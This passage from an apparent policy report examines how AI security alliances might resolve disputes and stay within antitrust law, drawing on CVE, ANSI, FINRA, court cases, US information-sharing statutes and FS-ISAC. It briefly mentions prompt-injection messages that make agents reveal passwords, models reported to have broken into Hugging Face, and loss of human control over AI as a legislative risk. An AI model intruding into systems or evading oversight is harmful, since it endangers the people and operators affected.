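A recent dispute took far longer than those deadlines suggest. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, described it in *a CVE dispute* (2026). Curl could wrongly accept a website's security certificate if the site's name began with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. The developers fixed the bug in December 2025 but thought an attack so unlikely that they refused to issue a CVE number. Stenberg argued that because curl runs in about thirty billion places, every number creates work for security teams around the world. The person who had reported the bug complained to MITRE, a US non-profit that acts as a top-level Root, and the complaint reached curl on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked for curl's reasons again in May and June, got much the same answer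 each time, and agreed with curl on 24 June, after 134 days.

Workload may be part of the explanation. MITRE (2026) describes a year in which AI has made handling such flaws much harder for everyone involved. If an issuer refuses to assign a number, MITRE puts the dispute in the same queue as all its other requests.

MITRE calls itself neutral and has no commercial interests in the products. Organisations that decide disputes at lower levels can be less detached. Red Hat, for example, is a software company that decides complaints about the issuers it supervises, although a party can appeal its decision to MITRE. MITRE is also the programme's secretariat and an issuer of last resort, so it may both rule that an entry should exist and write it.

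The programme can leave a dispute unresolved by keeping the entry in the public list with a "disputed" tag and an explanation, so that users can judge for themselves. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by a member of the CVE Board, counted 40,480 entries for 2025. Only 120 had the tag in early January 2026, and issuers had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. For 2024 the figures were 105 and 82, so a dispute was much more likely to end in withdrawal that year. The counts leave out cases like curl's, in which there was never an entry to tag. CVE Board minutes record a suggestion that a group with several perspectives should settle entries that would otherwise stay disputed permanently. Other participants saw more value in showing both sides.

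An AI alliance could do the same with a contested jailbreak by immediately sending members the report, marked as disputed, with the developer's objection attached. Members could then run the test themselves. The label would be less useful in a dispute about a leak, because it would harm the accused firm before anyone had examined the evidence.

Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, if a flaw is already public and the responsible issuer refuses to assign it a number or fails to answer within 72 hours, a Root has to decide whether the flaw is real. If it is, the Root must have another issuer assign the number within a further 72 hours. An issuer that cannot decide after an honest effort should lean towards assigning a number. For serious or repeated violations, the CVE Board can revoke an organisation's right to issue numbers.

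### Appeals over US standards

Organisations that ANSI accredits to write US standards must have an appeals mechanism that is "identifiable, realistic, and readily available" (ANSI, 2025). A party that loses there can appeal to ANSI's Board of Standards Review. The final level of appeal, according to ANSI's *Appeals Board*, is a body of nine to 18 people chosen to reflect ANSI's membership categories.

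In August 2026 the review board reversed the approval of a standard because its developer could not show that it had looked into a complaint. The standard, from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS), set minimum training for people who examine disputed documents. Earlier guidelines had let trainees spread the equivalent of two years' full-time training over as many as four years. Andrew Sulner, a document examiner, argued that supporters of full-time training had dominated the committee and removed the part-time option. AAFS answered that its standard was, if anything, more flexible than the earlier guidelines.

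In January 2024, Sulner and six others claimed in writing that one group dominated the AAFS committee. AAFS (2026) pointed out that two appeal panels had already rejected this idea. But AAFS had no record of any investigation of the written claim, and ANSI (2026) held that the missing record was enough to reverse the approval, whether or not the claim was true. ANSI added that one side can dominate even a committee with balanced numbers. The six panel members came from other standards organisations and had no obvious stake in how document examiners train, although their own employers could one day face the same kind of complaint.

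ANSI held its hearing ten weeks after Sulner's appeal and suspended the approval while it considered the case. By then the written claim was two and a half years old. Even a quick outside review can come late if the rules let the first body delay action on a complaint.

Sulner wanted ANSI to insist on the return of the part-time option. ANSI refused, because its review board judges procedure and has no authority over technical content. AAFS can investigate the claim, document its findings and submit the same text again. If SAFA adopted ANSI's process, a small AI developer that objected to one of SAFA's testing rules could get the rule sent back but could not get it changed.

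### Discipline and arbitration at FINRA

SAFA's planners modelled their body on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, which has separate procedures for misconduct and for disputes over money. In a misconduct case, FINRA's enforcement department files a complaint. A hearing officer and two industry panellists hear it, according to the exam-preparation site CertFuel. They have 60 days from the start of the hearing to decide, according to Achievable, a similar site.

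Either side then has 25 days to appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, where people from outside the industry hold at least half the seats. The council may increase or reduce a penalty, and FINRA does not actively enforce the penalty during the appeal, according to FINRA's *National Adjudicatory Council*. Penalties go up to expulsion. FINRA can also order a firm to compensate harmed customers, according to its *Adjudications & Decisions*. FINRA's board may review the council's decision, after which the firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees FINRA, and then to a federal court.

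All these steps can take years. FINRA sanctioned the broker Alpine Securities in 2022, and the council upheld its expulsion in March 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025). The council still put the expulsion on hold until the SEC had reviewed it. Alpine was also fighting FINRA in court, where judges had doubted that FINRA could expel a firm on a fast track without prior SEC review. Since June 2025, expulsions have generally had to wait for that review, or for the 30 days in which a firm can ask for one, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Pauses Broker Expulsions for SEC's Thorough Review Process*. The delay doesn't apply to a firm that never asked for a hearing or that skipped FINRA's own appeals.

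Business disputes between two member firms go to arbitration under FINRA's *Code of Arbitration Procedure for Industry Disputes*. The arbitrators in these cases all have ties to the industry. FINRA publishes their awards, but the arbitrators have to give detailed reasons only if both sides ask for them. A court can set an award aside only for serious faults such as corruption or evident bias. A firm that does not pay within 30 days risks suspension, which gives the award more force than a private promise to pay.

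FINRA's use of industry panellists is less of a problem because the SEC, which doesn't compete with anyone, can overrule them. SAFA's planners first wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it. If they copied FINRA's procedure now, the final appeal would be to SAFA itself.

### Mediators, experts, arbitrators and courts

An alliance's agreement can send disputes between members to an outsider instead of leaving the alliance to judge them. The usual options differ in speed, secrecy and whether the result guides later cases.

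| Method | What it produces | Speed | Secrecy | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A settlement, if both sides accept one | Days to weeks | High | None |
| Expert determination | An answer to a technical question or a valuation, binding if the contract makes it so | Weeks | High | None |
| Arbitration | A binding award | Months to years, with urgent orders in weeks | Usually high, if the contract requires it | Not binding on later arbitrators |
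| Court | A binding judgment | Often years, with urgent orders in days | Low, though judges can seal trade secrets | Yes, especially from appeal courts |

Mediation suits an argument about a publication date, because both firms may accept a date between today and 90 days from now. It works badly if one firm gains from every day of talks. In that case, the agreement needs to set a date when the warning will go out if mediation has failed.

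An independent expert can test whether a jailbreak works or compare two companies' logs after an incident. Such experts are hard to find because the people who understand the newest AI models best often work for the developers, or hope to, and an outside specialist may need access to a model that its owner guards closely. An alliance could agree on a list of experts before any dispute arises, when no member knows which experts would favour its side.

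Arbitration can handle disputes over contract terms as well as facts, and it can be fairly quick in an emergency. The International Chamber of Commerce's 2021 rules give an emergency arbitrator 15 days from receiving the file to make a temporary order. But other members may never learn how the arbitrators interpreted a term that also appears in their own agreements. An alliance of 120 members could solve this by publishing short rulings without names, but in an alliance of six, everyone would know whose case it was.

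Of the four options, only courts let a firm act against someone who never signed the agreement, such as a journalist's source or a departed employee's new company. A member can also challenge the alliance in court. But a firm that sues over a leaked flaw may have to describe the flaw in court papers, which attackers can read unless the judge seals them.

### What AI alliances have published

CoSAI's appeals procedure is public because OASIS publishes one set of rules for all its open projects. The AI Alliance has a remedy for projects that break its openness requirements, but that remedy would not help a firm whose confidential warning had leaked.

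The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses helps members recognise misuse, but the Forum's governance and membership pages include no procedure for expelling a firm that ignores the list. SAFE's reported rule against vetoing lessons would settle in advance one argument about publication. Neither SAFE's announcement nor SAFA's plan, as first made public, included penalties. Confidential membership agreements may set out further procedures, since commercial contracts often contain an arbitration clause.

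### One misuse claim under three procedures

Suppose that in January 2027 firm A sends the other members of its alliance 4,000 messages that attackers have used to make AI agents reveal passwords. On 1 June firm B starts selling a filter that protects agents from such messages. A tests the filter and finds that it blocks three harmless nonsense phrases, which A had planted among the 4,000 messages to detect copying.

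B could deny using the data, but the planted phrases make that hard to believe. B has a better defence if the alliance uses the Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses, which includes "safeguards", because a filter is a safeguard. A would reply that members may use the data only to protect their own models, and that B is selling the filter. Whoever decides the dispute therefore has to establish whether B trained the filter on A's messages and whether the agreement allows members to charge for a safeguard.

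**An OASIS appeal.** If A had put the messages in a CoSAI project, its claim would almost certainly fail, because contributors there publish under open licences, and the common software licences on OASIS's list allow commercial use. If the chairs had excluded A from the meeting that discussed the filter, A could appeal and might get the discussion reopened. B would still be able to sell its product, because the appeal procedure covers how OASIS projects make decisions, not what members sell. The procedure is also designed for public work, so a firm with secret attack data should not have shared it there.

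Under **discipline on FINRA's model**, A complains to the alliance's enforcement staff, who can demand B's training records. Suppose they file charges on 1 October 2027, a hearing begins on 1 February 2028, and the panel takes its full 60 days. It finds against B on 1 April, fines it and orders it to withdraw the filter. B appeals on 26 April, the last possible day, and the order has no effect until the appeal ends. By then B has been selling the filter for almost 11 months, and customers may already want something newer.

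A might receive nothing, because FINRA's restitution is for harmed customers and A is a competitor. The two industry panellists could also have a conflict of interest. If they work for firm C, which is developing its own filter, their employer would benefit from either ruling, because a ruling against B would remove a rival and a ruling for B would let C use A's messages too. The alliance could exclude panellists from firms with a competing product, but with only a handful of large AI developers, that might exclude everyone.

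Under the sharing agreement, A asks an emergency arbitrator to stop sales and could have an order by late June or July 2027. Three arbitrators then take over and appoint an expert to examine B's training records without showing them to A. Arbitration is the most likely way to stop B in time and get A compensated.

The payment may still be small. If B earned $8 million from the filter and the expert attributed a tenth of the filter's performance to A's messages, the arbitrators could award $800,000. B would object that A lost nothing, because A had shared the data for free and had no filter of its own to sell. A sharing agreement can avoid that argument by fixing a sum for misuse in advance, or by requiring a firm to hand over whatever it earned from the misuse.

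The arbitrators could order B to retrain the filter without A's data, though someone would have to check that B had. They could expel B only if the agreement gave them that power. The award would bind only A and B. If the award stayed secret, firm C could sell a filter trained on the same 4,000 messages the next month, and A would have to prove its case again.

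## What courts and competition authorities have decided

Members of an alliance can agree to settle their disputes privately, but they cannot waive antitrust law, which also protects outsiders. A developer that an alliance turns away can sue under that law, and so can customers who pay more because their suppliers have stopped competing.

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. A security alliance raises questions under the Act because competitors meet there regularly, often in confidence, and could use the meetings to fix prices or shut out a newcomer. Judges treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal "per se", whatever the motive, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most other agreements, including most exchanges of security information, case by case under the "rule of reason",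 which compares the harms and benefits to competition. A firm that loses owes private plaintiffs three times their losses, so company lawyers worry even about cases they would probably win.

### Allied Tube and the packed vote

The National Fire Protection Association, a private US body, publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied recruited 155 of them, including employees of divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted as planned, the other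 members supported plastic by 390 to 164.

Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, appealed to the association's board. The board let the vote stand because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. Indian Head then sued, and a jury awarded it damages of $3.8 million, to be tripled.

Allied argued that, because governments adopt the code, its campaign was a form of lobbying and therefore exempt from antitrust law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. It held that a company with money at stake cannot claim that exemption when it votes on the decision in a private body made up of market participants. Allied was liable even though the jury had found that it broke none of the association's rules and acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe.

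Companies can still argue against a rival's product on technical grounds. But an alliance can't defend a packed vote just by showing that it followed its own rules, so it needs rules that make packing difficult. It could close the list of voters some weeks before each vote. A limit on votes per corporate group, like OpenSSF's, would have stopped Allied from packing the vote with its own employees, but not with the independent sales agents it also recruited. In an AI alliance, a member could similarly recruit start-ups that depend on its chips or models.

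### Hydrolevel and the ruling written for a rival

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, and volunteers from industry answer questions about what the code means. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, the dominant maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel's device had a short time delay.

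A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME about devices with a delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead and suggested that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

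In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three for its volunteers' scheme, although ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. Customers believed the volunteers' answer because it came from ASME, which had put the volunteers in a position to speak for it. The Court also reasoned that liability would give standards bodies a motive to police their volunteers.

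AI alliances depend heavily on engineers from member firms. If an engineer from one developer used an alliance's name to declare another developer's safeguard defective, the alliance and the engineer's employer could both owe damages. A rule against judging one's own competitors would help, but it would not have been enough at ASME, where the chairman who wrote the damaging answer worked for an insurance company, not a maker of boiler devices. An alliance would also need a second reviewer with no link to the person requesting the ruling, and it should let the affected firm respond before issuing it.

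### Northwest Stationers and expulsion

Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers. In 1978 its members expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without giving it notice, a reason or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices but lost its share of the profits, worth about $10,000 that year. The cooperative later said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific believed the other members were punishing it for also selling wholesale.

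In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a cooperative's expulsion of a member, Pacific, was not illegal in itself. Pacific would first have had to show that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something firms need to compete. The lack of a hearing did not determine whether the expulsion was legal.

Expulsion therefore becomes riskier for an alliance as membership becomes more valuable. A member that loses only a newsletter of security tips has little basis for a complaint. If Akrites expelled a security company, that company might learn of flaws in widely used software weeks after its competitors, and a court would look more closely. A written reason and a hearing would help the alliance show that it was not just removing a competitor. But *Northwest* does not require either, so a firm that wants them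 needs them written into the charter before it joins.

### What US agencies have said about security sharing

A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and the department answers in a business review letter. In 2000 the department cleared an exchange planned by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body. Energy companies would share good security practice and warn one another of attacks as they happened, but would not discuss prices, purchasing or future products. The department thought the exchange might help competition by making security cheaper.

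In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint policy statement after finding that lawyers were advising companies not to share warnings with competitors. The agencies wrote that antitrust was not, and should not be, a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that data on attacks is usually technical and very different from data on prices or business plans. In October 2014 the Justice Department cleared a platform planned by the security company CyberPoint, where members would report attacks anonymously and work together on remedies. Its rules would keep prices, costs and similar data off the platform.

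Frontier Model Forum members share three kinds of information: flaws, threats and capabilities of concern. The first two resemble what the department cleared, the third less closely. A report that an unreleased model can break into a defended network also reveals information about a future product, which EPRI's members had promised not to discuss. Such a report is easier to defend if it omits the launch date and business plans and goes only to security staff.

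A business review letter applies only to the plan the applicant described, the department can change its mind, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The agencies also withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. In February 2026, they asked for comments on possible replacements. In the meantime, they advised companies to consult the statutes and case law.

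The withdrawal of the old guidelines probably hurts small AI developers more than the largest ones. The guidelines presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market, a presumption that ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) defends. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum would have had trouble meeting that limit in any market for advanced models, but a group of small developers might have met it easily. Several commenters, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, have asked the agencies to include AI in any new guidance.

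### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress turned much of the 2014 statement into law with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" (such as the address of an attacking server or details of a software flaw) for security purposes, or by helping one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts.

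Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* lists the Act's other protections as limits on liability, an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and limits on the loss of legal privilege. The liability protection applies to sharing information. If a company's AI agent breaks into a hospital, the hospital can still sue the company over the break-in, even if the company could not be sued for warning others about it.

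Companies have had trouble relying on the Act because Congress keeps renewing it for only a few months at a time.

| Date of the measure | Act in force until | Gap before the measure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 30 September 2025 | None |
| 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | About six weeks |
| 3 February 2026 | 30 September 2026 | A few days |
| September 2026 | 11 December 2026 | None |
| Bill of 8 December 2026, not yet law | 19 March 2027, if the extension matches the rest of the bill | None, if Congress passes it in time |

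On 8 December 2026, three days before the Act was due to expire, the House introduced a bipartisan bill to extend it and fund the government through 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Banks, utilities and other industries want the Act renewed through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

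Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay in a long renewal of the Act to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee. Paul will not support a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech; the Act's antitrust provisions are not the obstacle. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and the committee's expected new chair, Maggie Hassan, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

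The lapses also gave some evidence of how much the Act matters. The Congressional Research Service warned in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* that private exchange of threat information "may collapse" without it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. The Alliance's members already had contracts and working relationships when the Act first lapsed. Most AI alliances are younger and may have more members still waiting for their lawyers' approval.

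It is also unclear how much AI information the Act covers. If a criminal group tries to steal a model's weights, the addresses it uses are ordinary threat indicators. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent is harder to classify, because the attacker harms nobody's computer system. A finding that a model can design such weapons without any attack fits the Act's definitions even less well. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he would like Congress to add terms such as distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers.

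### What the Banks–Schiff bill would exempt

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to fill this gap on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Their main argument concerned China. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), a summary of the bill, cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Google is among the bill's supporters.

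The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

- theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
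- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these
- unauthorised access that could lead to any of these or that benefits one of the four countries

Under the bill, companies could exchange information and assistance about these risks in good faith, as long as at most an insubstantial part of this activity had another purpose. A recipient would lose the bill's protection if it used the information for anything but security, or if it lacked reasonable internal controls against other uses. This would give members a legal reason to follow permitted-use rules that now rest on contract.

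Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI if their sole purpose was to reduce one of the six risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice naming the risk and the planned restriction. The bill requires no approval or waiting period, so an agreement could start the same day. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn why a model was delayed.

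In either case, the exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove its good faith and exclusive purpose to win. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies could not prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk.

The bill lists conduct that stays illegal, including price-fixing and boycotts. As worded, the list applies only to exchanges of information and assistance, but the sponsors' summary presents it as a general limit. The difference matters little for price-fixing, because companies could hardly prove that they fixed prices exclusively for safety. It could matter more if three large developers agreed to limit the use of AI in a way that happened to hurt a fourth.

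Membership rules would get no protection, so an alliance that turned away or expelled a competitor would still have to defend itself under cases such as *Northwest*.

### The case for an exemption

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by Schnabel and Crane of the Law Reform Institute, makes the fullest case for the bill. They argue that engineers who find a flaw need to call their counterparts at other companies immediately, but legal review takes so long that many never ask for it. Business review letters often take months. Schnabel and Crane also want new agency guidance, but they point out that it would not protect companies from private plaintiffs or state-law claims.

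Schnabel and Crane's best evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. He said the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. This is a specific example of cooperation that looks lawful but has not happened. However, the Forum's members would gain from an exemption, and Schnabel and Crane disclose that their institute advised the bill's sponsors.

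Schnabel and Crane concede that competitive pressure and personal rivalries, as well as fear of antitrust law, may keep companies silent. In the sharing models, firms would withhold information even if the law were perfectly clear. Schnabel and Crane also accept that the 2015 Act may not have changed much about what was legal, and think it helped mainly by making the law clear enough for lawyers to approve sharing.

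OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on whether companies need an antitrust exemption. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, did not expect to need one and pointed out that airlines already share sensitive safety information (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks companies have more room than the debate suggests. He writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes give differing degrees of protection and oversight.

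### The case against an exemption

Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They propose a structure that safety talks could use until Washington provides leadership.

In September, Yildirim reported, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected that the companies were asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Regulation could keep new competitors out, and an exemption would let the protected incumbents cooperate. The objection is stronger against a standards body like SAFA, whose rules could raise small developers' costs, than against an exchange of attackers' addresses.

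Politicians in the governing party have also opposed an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But other senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

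In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' anonymous answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent said industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because the agencies could withdraw it more easily than Congress could repeal a law. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope without clear rules.

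The experts' answers to the Chamber are weak evidence against an exemption for threat data, because the Chamber did not report how many experts answered and asked them only about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Schnabel and Crane's evidence is also uneven, because Meserole's testimony about the Forum supports an exemption for sharing much better than one for delays. Congress could pass the sharing provision alone, which would give alliances most of the legal certainty they need to share warnings and let legislators debate slowdowns separately.

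### Why agreeing to slow down is different

Firms that exchange a warning can each still decide how to respond. An agreement to hold back their models removes that choice and deprives customers of the benefit of competition between them. A judge could treat such an agreement as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider that argument, because a defence under the rule of reason cannot rest on the claim that competition itself is harmful. Developers who argue that racing one another makes AI dangerous would face the same objection. They could reply that the engineers restricted prices, while a short joint delay for testing might make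 better products possible. No Supreme Court decision has settled whether that difference is enough to justify a delay.

In 1969 the US Justice Department also sued over slow innovation, accusing the four large US carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces air pollution. Their research agreement had looked like cooperation for the public good. The companies settled that year without admitting guilt and agreed to stop restricting one another's work on the equipment. The alleged delay differed from a pause for safety because it kept a safer product from the public. An AI alliance could do the same if its members agreed not to release better safeguards before their rivals did.

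The table applies these rules to invented examples. The assessments are estimates, since no court has yet ruled on most of these situations.

| What the members do | Likely treatment under existing law | Effect of the Banks–Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange addresses used to steal a model | Low risk, with an exemption while the 2015 Act is in force | Protected |
| Exchange a jailbreak that helps to make weapons | Case by case, low risk | Protected |
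| Reveal what an unreleased model can do and when it will launch | Case by case, higher risk | Capability probably protected, launch date probably not |
| Agree to refuse customers suspected of distillation | Could count as a boycott | Possibly protected as a limit on use, after notice |
| Expel a member | Case by case, unless members control something essential | Not protected |
| Agree to hold back new models for 60 days | Possibly illegal per se | Protected after notice, if safety is the exclusive purpose |

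An alliance can avoid much of the risk by letting each member decide how to respond. For example, it can circulate a list of suspicious accounts and let each firm check its own records and choose whom to block. A vote requiring all members to block the same customers would be much harder to defend.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of a subscription.

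According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. Amodei published the essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown that day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each expressed agreement. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin giving the public confidence in its safety.

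The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, since the Sherman Act does not stop competitors from holding the same opinion. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs in such cases to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. It is not obvious that four executives promised one another anything by endorsing a general idea. Anthropic came closer to an offer when it wrote earlier, as Lawfare noted, that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

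The subscribers must also show that they lost something, such as earlier access to a better model. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, which the law protects as lobbying. Allied Tube wrongly claimed that it was doing this kind of lobbying.

A formal alliance could be easier to sue than four executives who post their opinions, because its minutes and votes would prove that the members had agreed on something. The case would then depend on whether the agreement was reasonable. An alliance that only exchanges warnings can safely keep such records, which may even help its defence, but if the members vote on release dates, the records would be evidence against them.

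### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU competition law also distinguishes technical cooperation from agreements to hold technology back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and had assured one another that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission told them that they could lawfully standardise the tank's filler neck and discuss the fluid's quality, which they had also done.

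Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on standards will normally be lawful if anyone affected may take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. SAFA might not meet these conditions if three developers wrote the rules and others had to follow them. EU cybersecurity law encourages voluntary sharing of security warnings but leaves the competition rules in force, so members have no general exemption like the one in the US Act of 2015.

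Under its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority will give competitors an informal opinion on a plan, though not a formal exemption. If they discuss the plan openly and the authority raises no concerns, it will not fine them later. The guidance does not cover AI safety, but a similar scheme would let an alliance test one proposed rule at a time, and the authority could still object if the rule began to hurt competitors.

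## What happened in older information-sharing bodies

Competition law gives rivals considerable freedom to exchange warnings, but it can't make them do it. Banks, security companies, social media platforms, nuclear operators and pilots have set up bodies for this purpose, some decades ago, and each relies on a different motive for sharing.

### FS-ISAC and unsigned warnings

Financial firms founded the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999. At first only a small group of mostly large firms paid to belong. In 2003 the US Treasury put $2 million into rebuilding the centre so that its alerts could reach smaller institutions too. By 2023 it had members in more than 75 countries, according to FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023).

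Each firm's annual dues depend on its exposure to cyber risk, which FS-ISAC estimates from criteria such as assets, revenue and clearing customers. Firms in higher membership tiers get more access. FS-ISAC's list of benefits gives firms in the top tier unlimited accounts on the alert service, and those in lower tiers between 10 and 100. The security chiefs of firms in the top four tiers meet every month in a private forum. Small American banks and credit unions can choose to receive only the critical alerts.

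Candidates for the FS-ISAC board apply to a nominating committee, which puts together a slate for the members to elect, the organization explained when it announced new directors. If the slate has only as many names as there are seats, the committee effectively chooses the directors. A high fee does not buy a seat, unlike at OpenSSF, but large banks can do well under this system. Bank of America's security chief has chaired the members' board, as Risk.net reported in *Bank of America’s Kris Fador Elected FS-ISAC Board Chair*.

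FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in effect since 2022, don't require members to share anything. The rules are meant to make warnings easy to give. FS-ISAC checks that a submission comes from a member, so it knows who was attacked, but it leaves the sender's name out of the alert unless the sender agrees to be identified. Unlabelled information counts as AMBER, which means recipients may share it only within their own organisation and with a few service providers bound to secrecy. These duties continue after a firm leaves FS-ISAC.

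The rules also keep regulators out of the members' channels, except for named staff who need the information to protect their own systems. This lets a bank share details of a break-in there without its supervisor seeing them. Central banks and supervisors have a separate forum, CERES, where FS-ISAC promises their anonymous submissions the same protection. This arrangement is clearer than SAFE's, under which it is still uncertain whether "non-controlling observers" may read confidential reports.

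FS-ISAC has also published a procedure for misconduct and disputes, which most AI alliances have not done. Members may not discuss prices or business plans, or use the forums to organise a boycott. The board reviews any breach and can end a firm's membership without refunding the rest of its annual fee. Other disputes go to a single arbitrator in New York, Paris or Singapore, depending on where the parties are based. Neither the parties nor the arbitrator may reveal that the arbitration took place.

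Even with these rules, the largest members wanted a smaller group. In 2016 eight of the biggest US banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, set up their own centre under FS-ISAC to study threats to the whole financial system. They could discuss more there than in front of thousands of other firms. The centre later became a separate organisation and admitted energy companies. Smaller banks still received alerts but were not included in the closer exchange.

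Attackers have also used FS-ISAC to target its members. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that in early 2018 someone tricked an FS-ISAC employee into giving up a password, then used the account to send members a malicious link. Members open such messages because they trust the sender. An AI alliance's host would be an even more attractive target, since it might hold working jailbreaks and details of unpatched software flaws.

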